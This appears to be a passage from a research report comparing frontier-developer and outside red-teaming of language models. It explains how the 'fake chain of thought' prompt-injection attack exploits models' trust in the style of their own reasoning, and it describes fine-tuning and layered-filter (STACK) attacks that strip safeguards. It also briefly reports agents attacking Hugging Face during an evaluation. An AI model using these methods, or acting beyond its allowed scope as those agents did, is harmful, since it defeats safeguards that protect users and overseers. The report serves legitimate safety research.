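A developer can also estimate the total number of techniques by comparing two attackers that search independently. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ techniques, with *m* in common, the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. AutoPI found 31 techniques that worked and its three rivals together found 28, with 25 in common. The formula gives a total of about 35, close to the 34 that the attackers found between them.

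That is every technique in PIAtlas, so Qwen3.6-35B failed against all of them at least once. But real attackers are rarely independent, and if they tend to find the same easy techniques, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The labellers could also choose only from the techniques in PIAtlas, so a successful attack that used a 35th technique would have received one of the existing labels or none.

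## What do frontier developers add to academic work, and what do outsiders still supply?

Frontier developers can attack their own models with more computing power and inside information than a university has, and they can change a model once an attack succeeds. Outsiders can test things a company left out of its own tests and publish results it would rather not see. The companies have documented some of their advantages and only asserted others.

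| Advantage | What developers have documented | What they have only asserted | What outsiders can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | OpenAI's attackers have read their targets' hidden reasoning | This helps OpenAI stay ahead of real attackers | Open-weight models that show their reasoning |
| Model internals | Anthropic screens conversations with a probe on Claude's activations | White-box access will help OpenAI find attacks earlier | The internals of open-weight models |
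| Computing power | OpenAI compares GPT-Red's training with that of its GPT-5 models | GPT-Red was the largest documented safety training run | Smaller models and shorter training |
| Realistic agent tasks | OpenAI describes how it converts ordinary training tasks into attack exercises | The exercises cover a very wide range of work | Simulated tools and websites |
| Production traffic | Anthropic has measured refusals on real conversations | OpenAI learns from attacks that it sees in use | Jailbreaks posted online, and competitions |
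| Power to change the model | OpenAI and Anthropic have released retrained models and classifiers | Training on GPT-Red's attacks is what made GPT-5.6 robust | Retraining open-weight models |

Access to a target's hidden reasoning should help an attacker a great deal, but OpenAI has published no comparison of its attackers with and without that access. Outsiders also have a partial substitute in gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's model card, they show their full chain of thought.

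Developers' use of model internals for automated red-teaming is mostly a plan. In December 2025, OpenAI said its "long-term vision" was to make full use of its white-box access, knowledge of its own defences and computing power. GPT-Red, announced seven months later, still attacked by sending queries and had no access to its target's weights.

Production traffic may be less useful for training than it sounds. Wallace and colleagues count real attacks on products among the datasets they consider too small for large-scale training. Real traffic is more clearly useful for measuring over-refusal, because outsiders have no good way to find out what millions of ordinary users ask.

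Frontier developers' clearest advantage is that they can change their own models. A university group can retrain an open-weight model and show that a defence works, but only Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of Claude Fable 5.

### How ideas reached the companies

The GPT-Red paper cites nearly all the early attack papers, but the citations show only that Wallace and colleagues knew of that work by the time they wrote. Some passages are better evidence of adoption. They say they built their jailbreak exercises "as in prior work", and credit two papers, one of them on Self-RedTeam, the self-play system from the University of Washington. They also name three earlier projects as the closest to their own: Self-RedTeam, a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues on red-teaming as a game between models, and a system that trained an attacker against a classifier. They describe their contribution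 as a dramatic increase in scale, with many more kinds of task and target. So the basic idea of training an attacker and a defender together was public well before GPT-Red.

Researchers also carried ideas between organisations, and not only from universities to companies. Sam Toyer, one of GPT-Red's six lead authors, was first author of the academic paper on Tensor Trust, an online game whose players' attacks OpenAI used as a test. Milad Nasr and Christopher Choquette-Choo worked on Google's defence of Gemini before GPT-Red, so they carried knowledge from one competitor to another. Ilia Shumailov, another author of the Gemini paper, was at a start-up by October 2025. Andy Zou, GCG's first author, works at Gray Swan and is still affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety.

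Joint papers make it even harder to tell whether an idea came from a developer or an outsider. *The Attacker Moves Second* has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as ETH Zürich and Northeastern University. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues on the late-2025 injection competition has 31 authors. Nine worked at Gray Swan, five at British and American government institutes, and 17 at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which all had models in the ranking.

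### Who found the fake chain of thought?

The fake chain of thought is a good test of whether a company adopted an idea or reinvented it. OpenAI acknowledges concurrent work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, but says that GPT-Red found the attack independently. Ye and Cui are independent researchers, and Hadfield-Menell is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

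However, Ye and Cui had already used the attack in a contest that OpenAI ran. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the contest opened on 5 August 2025 and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in the smaller gpt-oss model. Ye and colleagues say in a longer account that they developed the attack for this contest and won. Durner, another entrant, describes their entry in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* as invented deliberations about an invented policy, added to the user's message, and says that it also worked on o4-mini. The winners knew the result by 23 September, when Holistic AI (2025) announced that it was one of ten winning teams.

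| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Competitors use fake chains of thought in Gray Swan's agent competition |
| September 2025 | Ye and Cui's entry is among the winners of OpenAI's contest |
| Late 2025 | The strategy has the highest success rate of 27 in the indirect injection competition |
| March 2026 | Ye and colleagues release their paper |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found the attack |

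Academics were also publishing attacks closely resembling this one. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, first released in 2024 and since updated, describes a 2025 method by Kuo and colleagues that alters a model's reasoning and feeds it back as part of the request.

None of this proves that OpenAI gave GPT-Red the idea of faking chains of thought. The company may have trained GPT-Red on human examples, or GPT-Red may have learned the attack from public write-ups in the training data of GPT-5.5, the model it started from. It may also have discovered the attack from rewards alone. In OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments, fake chains of thought appeared late in training, after simpler attacks. That is consistent with gradual discovery, but also with a model that had already learned the attack but didn't use it until the simpler ones stopped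 working.

OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing when the attack first appeared in its training logs and whether the training data included any contest entries. Either way, "concurrent" is a generous description, because OpenAI had given Ye and Cui a prize for the attack about ten months before it announced GPT-Red.

The timeline also shows that a developer can know about an attack well before its models resist it. GPT-5.1 came out after the contest and, unlike GPT-5.6, was still vulnerable to nearly all the fake chains of thought in OpenAI's test. Two outsiders supplied a working attack, but making a model resist it apparently took thousands of variations and a great deal of training.

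### Explaining why the attack works

Ye and colleagues also tried to explain the attack, which OpenAI's paper doesn't do in any detail. A chat model receives everything as one stream of text, with tags that mark the source of each part, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers suspected that models identify the source of text more by its style than by its tag.

To test this, they took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in each of five tags. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the model's activations which tag surrounded a token. The passages were the same, so the probe had only the effect of the tag to learn from. For a token *t* with activations *h*(*t*), they defined

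CoTness(*t*) = P(reasoning tag | *h*(*t*)),

which is the probability, according to the probe, that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning.

They applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's real reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a user tag. The style alone was enough for the probe to score the text as reasoning.

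A probe can detect information that a model never acts on, so the experiments on behaviour matter more. The researchers had a language model write fake reasoning for 313 harmful requests, and they sent each attack once without revising it. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The fake reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% against three sizes of GPT-5. In a separate test, fake reasoning got agents to upload a file of secrets in 56% to 70% of attempts.

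The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. But when another model reworded the fake reasoning to remove its style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording may have changed more than the style, but such a large drop strongly supports the explanation that the attack relied on style.

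It isn't clear how GPT-5.6 resists the attack. Ye and colleagues say that the best closed models can now mostly resist it, but seem to do so by learning to distrust their own reasoning rather than by recognising where the text came from. If so, imitating some other trusted source might still work. The GPT-Red paper contains a little evidence against that explanation. In four of the eight randomly chosen attacks it prints, GPT-5.6's reasoning mentions that the instruction came from a tool, a web page or a file. But a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones. The best check would be to use the probe on GPT-5.6 itself, which only OpenAI can do or allow.

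### Attacks and tests that developers didn't design

GPT-Red can search only within its threat model, which lets it change one tool output or a few files. Some of the most useful outside work uses a different threat model. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, summarises several examples on its page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*. In 2023 the group attacked GPT-4 through the service that lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. As few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove the model's core safeguards. In 2025 it reported that fine-tuning could also make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply fully with dangerous requests. Better prompt injections would not have revealed this weakness, because the attack is in the training data.

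FAR.AI also tested systems that protect a model with several layers of filters. Its attack, STACK, defeats the layers one by one. It succeeded 71% of the time on requests involving catastrophic risks, while conventional attacks never succeeded. If, for example, three layers each independently let through one attempt in ten, an attacker who has to get past all three at once needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can solve the layers separately and then combine the solutions needs about 30. A developer that tests only the complete system with general-purpose attacks could therefore badly overestimate its strength.

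Other outside tests look for harms that need no jailbreak. FAR.AI measures whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, including on topics such as radicalisation. In February 2026 it reported that the latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. FAR.AI ran these tests on its own benchmark, which doesn't measure whether anybody would be persuaded. A search for jailbreaks could easily miss the problem because it looks for ways around refusals, and Gemini rarely refused.

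Outside tests can also show that a developer's tests have become too easy. OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-Red that its latest models had already saturated common robustness tests, but Gray Swan still found many failures in GPT-5.6 with its own benchmark.

Open replications let other people inspect and repeat every step. Tava's experiment on lost diversity used much smaller models than OpenAI's, so it can't confirm any figure for GPT-Red, but it lets others study a problem that OpenAI describes only in words. Ye and colleagues published a notebook that demonstrates their probes, and Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their competition.

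### Who controls the verdict?

A test run by outsiders can still depend on the developer. For example, the public has only Anthropic's account of the favourable verdict that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave on Fable 5's safeguards. FAR.AI's persuasion study seems to be among the tests described here that depend least on developers, because FAR.AI chose the harm, designed the test and published the comparison itself.

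Independence often conflicts with access. CAISI learned how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was built before testing the released product, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third-party summary of a company post. CAISI then found two new security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed. Testers without that early access might have missed them. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government early access to its models and safeguards, help from its own staff, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Such access and support should improve the tests, but they also make testers depend on the company's continued cooperation.

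Publishing the terms of a test helps readers judge how independent it was. After its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the groups would publish the terms and scope of their engagement along with their findings. The model card for gpt-oss also helps readers by listing recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt.

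UK AISI can report problems that a company would have little reason to look for, as it did with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. But a government tester cannot fix a model and may have its own reasons to keep results private.

### Would developers pay for this work anyway?

One view is that outside funders should leave red-teaming to the companies, because a developer whose agent hands over users' data will lose customers and so has a strong reason to find the problem first. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI trained GPT-Red at the scale of a main product. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. It then lost 18 days of sales over a bypass it considered minor, which gave every developer another reason to invest.

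The opposing view is that a company will spend too little on problems that mainly harm other people. Suppose a set of tests costs $1 million and would save the company $600,000 in lost business, while sparing everyone else $5 million in harm. The tests are worth running, but the company would lose money by paying for them. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, whose victims are usually customers, than for radicalisation and fraud, which can hurt people who have never used the model.

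Biological weapons are among the risks that developers guard against most heavily, as UK AISI's timed attacks showed, even though almost all the harm would fall on outsiders. Fear of regulation or reputational damage, along with staff's own concerns, can make up for a missing commercial motive. Underinvestment is therefore more likely for harms that fall on outsiders and also get little attention from governments or the press.

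Public methods have a similar problem, because a company that pays for a better open test helps its rivals as much as itself. Companies do publish some of their methods, including the design of GPT-Red, but they have less reason to pay for the slow work of checking someone else's result. They also have a reason to prefer comparisons that make their own models look good.

Developers supplied much of the money known to have reached outsiders. They co-sponsored both of Gray Swan's large competitions, with UK AISI contributing public money. University researchers also won prizes in OpenAI's contest. Holistic AI and its partners at University College London received $50,000, and if all ten winners got the same amount, the prizes used up the whole fund.

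Prizes are a cheap way to buy ideas but a poor way to support a research group. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a German research centre, reports over 5,900 participants. About 600 entries competed for prize money that averaged roughly $830 per entry, and most entrants got nothing. The centre's own team studied weaknesses in reasoning-based safeguards and finished in the top 20, an impressive result that would not have paid a salary. The sponsor also chooses the target. OpenAI's contest covered one small open-weight model, so it couldn't directly reveal weaknesses in the classifiers or monitoring around ChatGPT.

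Outside funders would therefore probably achieve more by paying for tests of neglected harms, replications on open models, and evaluators who can publish an unwelcome result without losing their income. This work can be cheap, as with Ye and colleagues' attack, which needed no access to the target's weights and no repeated queries. Funders should avoid building a smaller GPT-Red to hunt for prompt injections, because OpenAI has the computing power to do that and customers who want it done.

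### Keeping strong attackers private

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal system, and there is a strong case for keeping it internal. OpenAI designed it to attack unfamiliar models and products without further training, so anyone who obtained it could use it against other companies' agents. Even a list of its best attacks could do damage, because the late-2025 competition showed that attacks that break one robust model often break others.

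Ye and Cui's attack shows the risk of publishing a method early. Their public contest entry described a method that worked on OpenAI's current products, probably months before the company had a good defence. Developers can replace the models they host, but nobody can recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

But secrecy also has drawbacks. No outsider can check GPT-Red's results or find out whether it would do as well against another company's model. The published description leaves out the code and the full set of exercises, so even a well-funded competitor could build something similar but not replicate it. Outside checks have mattered in this field. *The Attacker Moves Second* was able to overturn many reassuring results partly because the defences' inventors had published how they worked.

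That paper follows the old computer-security rule of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. It adds that a defence shouldn't count as secure if somebody could beat it with a day's use of a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Assuming an informed attacker is a good reason to publish defences, or at least to test them as if they were public. It is a much weaker reason to release a trained attacker model, because people can understand a defence well without having the best tool for breaking it.

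Dziemian and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for sharing their human-written attacks. They shared data privately with companies and government institutes, and publicly released the test software and 95 attacks on an Alibaba model, all of which had failed on every closed model. Other researchers can ask to have a model tested on the full set without seeing the attacks.

OpenAI could do much the same with GPT-Red. It could let UK AISI run the attacker on GPT-5.6 and, with permission, on other companies' models, and publish the success rates. The institute could also count the strategies GPT-Red uses and compare its attacks with those of human experts given the same targets and number of attempts. Outsiders would still have to trust the institute, but they would no longer have to rely on OpenAI alone to know how well GPT-Red works.
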